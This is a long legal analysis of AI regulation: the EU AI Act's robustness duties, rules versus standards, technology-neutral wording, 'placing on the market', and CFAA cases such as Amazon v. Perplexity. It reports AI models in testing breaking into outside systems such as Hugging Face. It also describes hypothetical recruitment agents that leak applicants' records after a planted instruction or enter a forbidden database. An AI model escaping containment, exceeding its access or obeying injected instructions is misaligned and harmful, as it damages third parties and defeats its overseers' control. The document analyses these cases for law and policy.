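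Which regulator comes next depends on the corporate structure. Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office supervises an agent if one company, or companies in the same group, made both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on. If the vendor uses a model from outside its group, a national authority supervises the agent. Two nearly identical recruitment agents could therefore face regulators with different ideas of what is appropriate. The Court of Justice can settle such differences, but only after a dispute reaches it.

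The order matters because each later decision-maker knows more than the vendor did. A court considers case 3 after the leak, when the dangerous combination of permissions looks obvious, and people who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A fair judge has to ask what a competent vendor would have found at the time, and the best evidence is often the vendor's own risk assessment. A careful vendor therefore has reason to record the risks it considered and rejected, though a careless one may prefer to write down as little as possible, even though Article 9 requires documentation.

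### The cost of rules and standards

Legal theorists have a general account of when open wording is worth these difficulties. They call a precise provision a rule and an open one a standard, which is different from a technical standard. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. General duties are standards, a closed list of attacks is close to a rule, and Article 15(5) is in between because it contains the words "where appropriate".

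In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner compared the costs of rules and standards. A rule takes more work to write, because legislators have to gather information and agree on details, but less work to apply. It also catches some harmless conduct, misses some harmful conduct, and becomes obsolete when circumstances change. A standard avoids much of this but requires more work in every dispute.

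In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver separated three qualities that people tend to combine under "clarity": whether a rule's words have a well-understood meaning, whether people can apply it without excessive effort, and whether it matches the policy behind it. He compared a rule that retires airline pilots at 60 with a standard that grounds any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk. The age limit is easy to understand and apply, but it grounds some healthy pilots and lets some unfit younger ones fly. A list of attacks has the same strengths and weaknesses.

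Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, and courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Writing a rule means doing this work once, so it is worthwhile when many similar cases will follow. For a rare or varied problem, waiting for a case to arise takes less work.

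Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 20 to write and 3 to apply. Suppose also that 15 cases arise each year for four years, or 60 in total.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 100 | 20 |
| Applying in 60 cases | 60 | 180 |
| Total | 160 | 200 |
| Total if the rule needs one rewriting | 260 | 200 |

The rule costs less as long as it stays current, but a single rewrite makes it the more expensive option. Each case costs 2 less under the rule, so a new version costing 100 has to last for 50 cases, or three years and four months, to recover its cost. OWASP revised its list for language models after 15 months and again after 21.

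The result depends on the assumptions. If adding one attack to an existing list costs 30 instead of 100, the rule's total is 190 and it remains cheaper than the standard. The number of cases matters even more. With 150 cases a year, the rule costs 700 over four years and the standard 1,820, so legislators could rewrite the rule eleven times and it would still cost less. Kaplow counted the effort of people following the law as well as that of courts, so by his count every vendor that seeks advice is a case. A duty that applies to thousands of similar products should probably contain more rules than one that applies to a handful of frontier developers.

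Standards can also get cheaper with use, because later parties can learn what to expect from early rulings. If the cost per case falls from 3 to 1.5 after the first ten cases, the standard's total cost drops to 125, below the rule's 160. American rulings on "reasonable" data security have had some of this effect. The effect depends on somebody publishing decisions, since competitors can't learn from a case that a vendor settles quietly.

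### What the cost example leaves out

The table includes the cost of making and applying law, but not the harm people suffer while its meaning is unclear. If the first decision on agent memory comes three years after the duty starts, some vendors will have done nothing about it by then. If a clear rule would have prevented harm worth 12 a year, the delay adds 36 to the standard's cost, making it 236. An outdated rule has a similar gap, between the invention of an attack and the next rewriting of the rule. During the gap, a vendor under a general duty risks a penalty and a vendor under a closed list does not, so the gap is less dangerous under a general duty, at least where vendors worry about penalties.

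The same total cost can also fall on different people. A large vendor can pay lawyers and security testers to find out what "appropriate" means, and can contest a regulator's view for years. A small one has to guess, and may buy far more protection than it needs or far less. The Digital Omnibus simplifies documentation and quality management for smaller companies, but it does not lower the required level of protection, so they still face the hardest part of the guess, which is how much protection is enough. Regulators also have limited resources. Colorado's new law came with $46,190 for the attorney general's department, on the assumption that enforcement would need an extra 0.4 of one employee. That might pay for checking whether companies send out notices, but it would cover little of the work in a dispute about whether an AI vendor had used reasonable care.

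Fair notice is a matter of justice rather than cost. A company should be able to find out what the law requires before it faces a fine. Colorado's 2024 act addressed this with its presumption of reasonable care. The new law instead gives companies time to correct mistakes. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally offer a company 60 days to fix a violation that it can still fix, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This works well for a missing notice but would work badly for a security duty, because in case 3 the applicants' records are already gone and no correction can bring them back.

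### Whether "appropriate" robustness can be tested

Engineers make a complaint similar to the one about fair notice. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that Article 15 sets objectives for robustness without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds, so providers have little idea how to demonstrate compliance. Researchers also disagree on what robustness means. A common starting point is that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output, but this leaves open what counts as small and which outputs matter.

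Tamponi and colleagues ask which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances it must withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the model. A filter that selects safe videos for children should reject some harmless ones to be sure of excluding the harmful ones. A system that looks for shoplifters may tolerate false alarms to avoid missing thieves. The same score on the same metric could be good for one system and unacceptable for the other. They propose general technical standards supplemented by more specific ones for each field, with a shared and regularly updated collection of tests.

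For the recruitment agent, the stable quality might be the order of the top ten applicants, and the disturbances might include unusual layouts, spelling mistakes and hidden instructions. An engineer can already test this. But Tamponi and colleagues define performance as how well a system does its intended task, so their answer to the two questions is too narrow for agents. A test for an agent also has to measure what else it does while doing the task, because in case 3 the shortlist could be perfect while the agent was emailing applicants' records to a stranger.

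Compliance with a duty to be "appropriate" can be checked at least partly, even though the word sets no pass mark. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into separate checks. For Article 15, these include stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, deliberate fault injection, attacks by a testing team, and a way to hand control to a person when the system fails. A vendor that has taken none of these measures would find it hard to call its system's robustness appropriate under any definition. However, most of the checks establish only whether a vendor ran a test, not how well the system had to perform.

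Article 9(8) partly fills this gap by requiring providers to test their systems before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose. A recruitment vendor would have to set a figure, for example that hidden instructions change the shortlist in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, and then show that the agent meets it. The vendor could choose an easy figure or an easy set of attacks, but a regulator can compare that choice with what competitors achieve on the public benchmarks, where results vary widely. Regulators can therefore test whether a system's protection is "appropriate" when its results are very strong or very weak, but results in between are open to dispute.

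Naming the attacks in a law would still leave borderline cases. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act names data poisoning as something a system must withstand, but does not specify how much poisoned data, or how large a loss of accuracy is too large. The vendor has to choose those thresholds and defend them whether or not the law lists attacks.

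## Technology-neutral wording and the assumptions it carries

Wording is technology-neutral if it names no technology, and general if it leaves open what people have to do. These qualities are separate, though a duty to ensure "appropriate" security has both. People who favour general duties often call them technology-neutral, as if the two terms meant the same thing.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
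| Neutral | "Report a personal data breach within 72 hours." | "Ensure an appropriate level of security." |
| Technology-specific | "Notify the regulator of every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations." | "Take suitable measures against adversarial examples." |

The EU's data protection regulation contains a rule much like the one about breaches. It applies whether a thief steals a laptop, a clerk misaddresses a letter or, as in case 3, an agent emails applicants' records to a stranger, and a company can easily check whether it has missed the deadline. The duty about adversarial examples names a specific attack but doesn't say how much protection is required. Providers who complain that they cannot tell what "appropriate" requires are objecting to vagueness, which legislators could often reduce without naming any techniques.

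### Several meanings of neutrality

Bert-Jaap Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), showed that people used "technology-neutral" for different aims. Some wanted law to regulate the effects of conduct, whatever the means. Some wanted equal treatment online and offline, so that a contract made online would count the same as one made on paper. Others wanted law that did not favour one technology over its competitors, or statutes that would not need constant revision.

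These aims can conflict. A one-cent tax on every letter and email would treat the two identically, but it would burden email far more because people send many more emails than letters.

Chris Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) distinguishes three kinds of neutral law. A technology-indifferent law, such as the law of murder, applies to conduct whatever the means. An implementation-neutral law singles out one kind of technology but does not favour any way of building it. Under "potential neutrality", a law's requirements happen to suit one implementation, but engineers could in principle adapt others to meet them.

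The AI Act singles out AI, so it is not technology-indifferent. It aims for implementation neutrality, since most of its duties are the same for a neural network and for a program that reasons from expert-written rules. But some of its terms achieve only potential neutrality.

The EU first enacted the principle for telecommunications, in a 2002 framework directive. Telephone, cable and mobile companies were starting to sell the same services over different networks, and the directive told national regulators to take into account that technologically neutral rules were desirable. Regulators were not supposed to decide whether households got the internet through a telephone wire or a television cable. The directive still allowed governments to promote particular services, such as digital television, where they could justify it. The reasoning was mostly about fair competition, so it does not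 by itself show that neutral wording lasts longer.

### The argument that neutral words last

In debates about AI, people mainly defend neutral wording on the ground that it will not go out of date. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Technology changes faster than legislatures amend statutes.
2. A law that names a technique is tied to the techniques of its day.
3. General words extend to new techniques without amendment.
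4. Therefore laws written in general words last longer.

Legislatures are usually slower than engineers, but sometimes not by much. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, whereas the Digital Omnibus took about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. Legislators were amending the Act during those months, so the speed of the procedure does not explain why they left Article 15 unchanged.

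A law that names a technique becomes dated only if the name is narrow. "Machine learning" has been a standard term for decades, while some names on OWASP's first list of risks for language models lasted fifteen months. A speed limit for "motor vehicles" also names a technology, but it did not need rewriting when people began to buy electric cars.

The argument for technology-neutral wording is weakest where it relies on general words, because somebody has to decide whether a new thing falls under an old word. American copyright law once gave composers rights over "copies" of their music. In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a perforated roll for a player piano was not a copy, because people could not read the music from it. The word "copy" names no technology, but the judges understood it in terms of sheet music, the technology they knew. Congress gave composers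 rights over mechanical reproduction the following year.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because saying that a law lasts can mean that nobody amends its text or that it keeps protecting people. A duty of appropriate security might stay in force for thirty years while regulators apply it only to the attacks they learned about in the first two years.

### Ohm's case for laws that expire

Paul Ohm questions whether laws should be written to last. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), he argues that a technology-specific law forces the legislature to reconsider the law when the technology changes, much as an expiry date would, while a neutral law extends to the new technology without a vote.

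The American rules on pen registers illustrate his concern. A pen register originally recorded the numbers dialled on a telephone line, and police could get permission to use one much more easily than permission to listen to calls. In 2001 Congress rewrote the definition to cover "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" in electronic communications generally. The new wording extended the rules to internet traffic, which can reveal much more about a person than a list of telephone numbers, and it will extend them to later kinds of communication without further debate.

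Ohm's argument works well for surveillance because the police are worse off when the law becomes outdated. If a statute lets them use one device and criminals switch to another, the police lose a power and have every reason to ask Congress for a new one. When the attacks named in a security law become outdated, the law restricts vendors less, so they have no reason to ask for an update. The people who would benefit from one, such as the rejected applicants in case 2, may not know that anything happened to them. Legislators therefore need some other prompt to update a specific law that restricts companies.

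### Schrepel's case against future-proofing

Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, argues that no AI law can survive technological change without revision. He reasons that AI develops through emergent properties, meaning abilities that nobody could have predicted from a system's components, so legislators cannot choose words today that will suit later systems. His example is AI agents, which he thinks no "definitional elasticity" in the original laws could have anticipated.

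Schrepel also checked eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria for how well a law can adapt. He found many review clauses and monitoring duties but little that would compel anyone to act on the results. His findings help show how the laws can change, but they don't measure how long the wording stays useful, because he examined the texts and not their application.

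The argument from emergence proves less than Schrepel suggests. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted email, but the law of fraud covers fraudulent emails. A general word fails to cover an unpredictable technology only if the technology lacks the feature that the word depends on. Schrepel seems to accept part of this, because his proposal keeps liability rules and fundamental rights in stable primary legislation and lets only the technical thresholds beneath them change quickly. He is right that a whole law cannot stay useful if nobody ever amends it, but some of its words can stay useful without amendment.

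### The case for punishing outcomes

Other critics of the AI Act's approach think it is not neutral enough. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) argues that legislators should not regulate AI as such. Because technologies change faster than human interests do, it argues, the law should punish bad outcomes "no matter the means". Killing someone with a hammer or a car is already illegal, so on this view killing with AI requires no new statute.

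Technology-neutral wording has much in its favor. A rejected applicant suffers the same wrong whether a neural network, an old keyword filter or a prejudiced manager rejected her, and a neutral law against discrimination gives her the same claim in each case. Courts have applied the old laws for decades, so lawyers can predict much of what those laws require. Companies can prevent the harm however they like, and the prospect of paying for it gives them a reason to do so before anyone gets hurt. Legislators also avoid having to define AI. Many ordinary programs come close to the boundary of Colorado's definition, though AEI is wrong to claim that it would include an ordinary light switch. The definition requires that a system "infers" how to generate its outputs, which a switch does not do.

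Laws against bad outcomes work less well for agents than for hammers, because they often depend on what a person intended or should have done. In case 3, no one at the employer or the vendor meant to send applicants' records to a stranger. A negligence claim would have to establish what precautions a careful vendor takes, the same issue that already arises under a duty of appropriate security. Some harm also cannot be undone, and a small vendor may be unable to pay for large losses.

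The interests that the law protects can also change, and outcome-based law works best when a harm has already been identified. European legislators began to write data protection laws in the 1970s because computers had made it easy to combine and search personal files. People had long wanted privacy, but the wrongs that the law already recognized did not protect it well against computers.

### From a list of techniques to general-purpose models

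In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission wrote that the definition of AI aimed to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". But the definition depended on an annex that listed techniques under three headings: machine learning, approaches based on logic and knowledge, and statistical approaches with search and optimisation methods. Software counted as AI if its developers had used at least one of these techniques, and the Commission would have had the power to update the annex.

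The list named specific technologies but was extremely broad. Read literally, "statistical approaches" might have covered a sales forecast in a spreadsheet. Legislators later dropped the annex. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* summarises the final Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, operates with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The 2021 definition also required "human-defined objectives", whereas the final one refers to explicit or implicit objectives. The final wording suits an agent better because an agent sets many of its intermediate goals itself.

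Dropping the list probably improved the Act, but the list wasn't the part that had gone out of date. ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, runs on a model built by machine learning, the first heading in the annex, so the old definition would have covered it without amendment.

The technology-neutral part of the Commission's proposal, which based the duties attached to a system on its use, was the part that failed. A program for screening CVs would be high-risk, but a program for playing chess would not. A language model can do both, and its developer may sell it without specifying a use. The developer therefore had few duties under the proposal, though it had made most of the decisions that determined how the model behaved. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists a chapter on general-purpose models among the Council and Parliament's changes to the proposal.

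France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models in a joint paper in November 2023, a few weeks before the political agreement. They argued that a two-tier regime would violate technology neutrality, and that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". Industry groups made similar objections. France and Germany each had a promising developer of such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which may have mattered as much as the principle. The three countries lost the main argument, and the final Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some duties. It adds stricter duties for models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

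A 2025 study in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* used this history to examine whether neutrality makes a law more future-proof. It analysed how EU institutions, companies and civil society groups used the two ideas in nine policy documents, including the final Act, that explicitly mention neutrality or future-proofing. It then considered how easily the Act's definitions cover new systems, how well the Act anticipates risks, and whether its enforcement arrangements can keep up.

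On all three, the author found that neutrality could help or hinder. The broad definition of AI helped, but so did the technology-specific rules for general-purpose models, without which the Act would have been badly out of date from the start. The author concludes that wording should be judged by whether it widens or narrows a law's reach as technology develops. The documents also show people using the principle for opposite purposes. Companies tended to cite it in favour of innovation and market competition, while civil society groups wanted a law that would keep protecting fundamental rights.

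Nine documents that mention neutrality are good evidence of how people argue about it, but they cannot show how long a law will last. The Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply, and the author accepts that the Act's future-proofing is so far only potential. The finding about general-purpose models does not depend on the documents, because anyone can check it by comparing the 2021 proposal with the systems people were using two years later.

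Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, are more critical of the addition. They call the computing threshold a significant departure from neutrality and expect it to become a poor measure of risk, because developers can now get strong performance from smaller models, for example by training them on the outputs of larger ones. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the three authors state that the views are their own. Their criticism is compatible with the journal study's conclusion, because naming general-purpose models as a category has served the Act well, even though the computing threshold for identifying the riskiest ones may not last.

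### Neutral terms that assume a finished product

The European Commission says that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The Act may still suit agents badly, as Gardhouse and colleagues argue, because these definitions determine only whether it applies to an agent. Its requirements depend on other terms, several of which describe a product that its maker finishes and then sells.

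| Term | What it assumes | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An output can be compared with a right answer | Carry out a long series of actions |
| Training data | Data shapes the system by adjusting its parameters | Change its behaviour by storing notes |
| Continue to learn | Learning after release happens in the model | Learn while the model stays the same |
| Intended purpose | The provider settles the use in advance | Choose tasks that nobody specified |
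| Placing on the market | The provider decides when the product leaves its hands | Reach outside systems before release |

None of these terms names a technology. Each made sense for the programs the drafters had in mind, such as a CV scorer that a vendor trains, tests, packages and delivers.

The accuracy figure that a vendor must declare can describe every copy of a scoring program because all the copies are the same. Two employers may buy identical recruitment agents in January but have noticeably different ones by March, because each agent has been storing its own notes. The declared figure is still true of the agent as sold, but both employers are now using agents that have changed since then.

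**Training data and learning.** On the readings discussed earlier, the false note in case 2 is not training data, and storing it is not learning, because the model's parameters stay the same. Yet the agent took in information, kept it and behaved differently afterwards, which is what most people mean by learning. The wording applies to all models alike, but on those readings it covers what a system stores in its parameters and not what it stores in notes. This is Reed's potential neutrality. As a result, the Act's rules on the quality of training data do not apply to notes that may do just as much to determine who gets an interview.

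A court could narrow that gap. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", and its definition of an AI system refers to "adaptiveness", which Recital 12 explains as an ability to change while in use. A reader could reasonably conclude from the two provisions together that an agent with a memory continues to learn. The vaguer "continue to learn" may therefore last better here than the definition of training data, which leaves much less room for interpretation because it expressly mentions the parameters.

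The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider supplies, including its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. That works for a tool sold to screen CVs. But an employer might tell a general office agent to "find us a new accountant by June", and the agent might then write an advertisement, collect applications, decide to rank them and start checking backgrounds. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, yet no one chose it as the agent's purpose before the agent started work.

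The Act partly answers this. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and the office manager's one-sentence instruction may have shifted those duties to the employer. But if the instruction did not change the purpose, because it never mentioned ranking, there may be no provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Meyers and colleagues similarly find that agents do not fit neatly into either the high-risk category or the one for general-purpose models, and that much of the risk now comes from how people deploy them.

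More broadly, Meyers and colleagues object that the Act assumes one company provides a model, another builds a system from it and a third uses the system. Real products often combine several models and services, and the Act barely mentions platforms that host thousands of models. They propose "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one way of dividing up the work unless a more important aim, such as accountability, requires it. They accept that it can be useful to make one company primarily responsible before sale, but after sale they would give every company in the chain a duty to share the information that others need.

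### Models that reached outside systems during testing

The most important dispute about a neutral term began in the summer of 2026 and concerns "placing on the market", a standard concept in EU product law. In the AI Act, it means first making a system or a general-purpose model available on the EU market. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before that point. This exemption makes sense for a toaster, because a faulty prototype can hurt only the people in the workshop.

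Agents built on OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, as described earlier. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google announced something similar in September. These models affected other companies' systems while still in testing.

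The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received one. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. In Bot Mutiny's retelling, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent them requests for information.

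Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed in Dublin that day that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. A request for information is an early step and does not mean that either company broke the law.

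Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* partly supports him, since it states that the Act does not apply to research, development and prototyping before release.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase badly fits a system that escapes and breaks into a real company. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies. The drafters were thinking of a planned trial, such as letting a few hospitals try a diagnostic tool. An escape is unplanned and serves no purpose that the developer intended.

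**The Commission's replies.** The Commission and its officials have offered at least three reasons why the Act might apply anyway.

| Reason | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of its large pre-training run | Unclear for a model that never reaches the market |
| Internal use may count as placing on the market | Internal testing is not obviously supply to anyone |
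| The Act becomes enforceable if an escaped model affects the EU market | The Act refers to an act of supply, not to an effect |

The Commission gave the first of these reasons to Soares, and it is persuasive for a model that the developer eventually sells. A company could hardly manage a model's risks properly if it started on the day of release. The same reason may also be enough for part of the Hugging Face case. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models involved as unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the EU market, OpenAI already had duties for it, and further testing of it was not pre-release testing. But OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident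 Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers might not have to report future ones.

Recital 97 gives some support to the idea that internal use can count. It excludes a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes, but only if, as Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* summarises, the company could supply its products and services without the model, and its use leaves individuals' rights untouched. A model that breaks into a platform with customers in the EU may well fail the second condition. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, goes further and argues that a model should count as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a working internal system with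 tools and permissions.

This reasoning has a gap, because failing the conditions of an exclusion removes one defence but does not establish that anybody placed the model on the market. Recital 97 treats a model built into a system as placed on the market when that system is on the market or in service, and the Act's definition of putting a system into service for the company's own use refers to use in the EU. A developer that tests a system on its own computers in California can argue that it has neither placed the system on the market nor put it into service.

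The third reason came from an anonymous Commission official, who told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and had an impact on the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". This rule is easy to understand and probably what most people would want the law to be. It also replaces the Act's formal trigger with an effect, as advocates of outcome-based law recommend. But the legislators wrote the formal trigger, and a company facing a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover will insist on it.

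Scannell's reading fits the wording better when the developer never released the model. A court might still side with the Commission, because the Court of Justice gives weight to a law's purpose, and it would be odd if a law about systemic risk did not cover a model just as it escapes the developer's control. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for such agents. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation soon. He thinks a promise to assess each incident separately does not give companies enough certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

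**Remedies for a model that is not for sale.** The same assumption affects what the AI Office can do. The Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell understated these powers in telling MLex that the office cannot restrict a model's availability and can only impose fines. But such a request is of little use against a model that was never on the market, whereas a requirement to repair the test environment would help. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators clarify which measures they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

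Liability law has a similar weakness. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel pointed out to Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. This defence protects a company if someone steals a defective prototype from its warehouse. It is harder to justify if the prototype leaves by itself and the company's security measures fail to stop it.

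According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares these incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is apt, but it does not help the Commission's legal argument. To keep dangerous organisms inside laboratories, the EU relies on a separate directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, not on product law. That directive requires containment measures and accident reporting whether or not anyone plans to sell the result. The AI Act has no equivalent chapter.

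"Placing on the market" can also cover too much. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish code or models alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may be subject to the Act, despite the Act's stated commitment not to interfere with research. A university group that shares a small experimental model could have duties that a large company avoids by not releasing a far more capable one.

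Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk arises with "technological availability", not when the public gets access. Legislators who agreed with him would need a different trigger for the duties. They could choose the moment a developer connects a model to the internet, but OpenAI never meant to give internet access to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A duty that began with the pre-training run, for released and unreleased models alike, would have covered that break-in without any argument about whether a model was on the market. However, that trigger would be technology-specific and would work only as long as developers keep building models with pre-training runs.

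## What happened to lists and general duties in cybersecurity law

AI law is mostly too new to show how its wording ages. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and Colorado replaced its duty of care before it took effect. The law of computer crime and data security has a much longer record. Some of its wording is at least forty years old, and courts have had to apply it to attacks that did not exist when legislators wrote it.

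This record consists of criminal laws, which punish attackers, and security duties, which require companies to guard against them. General words tend to cover more in a security duty than in a criminal law, because courts should resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in favor of the accused.

### Access "without authorization" since 1986

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to expand a 1984 law. Its central offence, which mentions no specific technique, is to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or exceed authorised access, and so obtain information.

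The law originally protected only specified computers, mainly government machines and those holding national security or financial data, as Smith (2026) recounts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, a federal appeals court opinion about an AI agent. In 1996 Congress extended the law to any "protected computer", which now includes almost every machine on the internet. The list of computers needed replacing within about a decade, but "access" and "authorization" are still in the statute.

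The first big test came two years later. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers and disabled several thousand of them. He had accounts at a few universities, so he argued that he had at most exceeded his authorisation, which the offence in his case did not cover. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, partly because he had used a mail program and a directory program in ways unrelated to their intended function, and had reached computers where he had no account.

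That reasoning applies quite well to case 3, in which a stranger's message gets the recruitment agent to email him other applicants' records. The employer's mailbox exists to receive messages, but the stranger used it to reach a database he had no right to access.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided what it means to exceed authorised access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search for police work. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they may lawfully reach. The majority compared this to a gate that is either up or down. It feared that the government's broader reading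 would make it a crime to read the news on a work computer against company policy.

By then the words were thirty-five years old, and appeals courts had long disagreed about them. The Court still left open whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password, or can be a rule in a contract. This leaves the law uncertain for AI agents, since website owners often try to keep them out by contract.

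### A shopping agent in customers' accounts

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store. When the assistant kept shopping there without identifying itself as an AI agent, Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law.

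Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about the same statutory words. On 9 March 2026, a district judge found that Amazon would probably win and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of users' Amazon accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). She considered the question close. In August, the appeals court cancelled the order.

The appeals court's reasoning depends on how the assistant works. It runs in a browser on the customer's computer, takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Smith concluded that it is the customer who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and an assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person".

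Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The same appeals court had held that users' permission was not enough once Facebook objected. Smith distinguished the case because the earlier judges had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and had focused their analysis on authorisation. That description of the ruling is accurate, but the distinction does little to help a website owner who had relied on the result.

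The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting this view, called the outcome right both legally and technically. The ruling does avoid an unattractive consequence of Amazon's theory, which might have made ordinary customers accomplices to hacking for using a shopping assistant on their own accounts. But it also makes liability depend on how an agent is built, even though the word "access" names no technology. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) suggests that the result may turn on whether the operator's own computers connect directly to the site. A company that ran the browser in its data centre could offer customers exactly the same service and find it much harder to defend itself.

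The deliberately narrow opinion covers only this record, leaves other kinds of claim open, and allows Amazon to keep regulating its store through its terms of service. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

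Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violates its conditions of use. Amazon writes its own contract terms, so it can name a new technology in them within days of its appearance. But the terms bind only those who have agreed to them, which is why Amazon originally wanted to use the CFAA.

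| Conduct | Years after 1986 | Latest main ruling | Did the words cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program copies itself across the internet (1988) | 2 | 1991 | Yes |
| A company sends messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook objects (2008) | 22 | 2016 | Yes |
| A police officer sells a search of a database he may use (2015) | 29 | 2021 | No |
| An AI agent shops in customers' Amazon accounts (2025) | 39 | 2026 | Probably not |

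The first three answers took between three and eight years. The fourth took less than a year, but it decided only whether Amazon could get an order before trial. Congress did not need to amend the verb for any of these cases, but in each one people had to act for years without knowing what the verb meant.

If the recruitment agent is a tool and not a person, then possibly nobody has broken this part of the CFAA in case 4, where the agent gets into a forbidden database by itself. The agent cannot commit the offence. The employer did not intend the access, because it had told the agent to stay out, and the vendor only supplied the tool.

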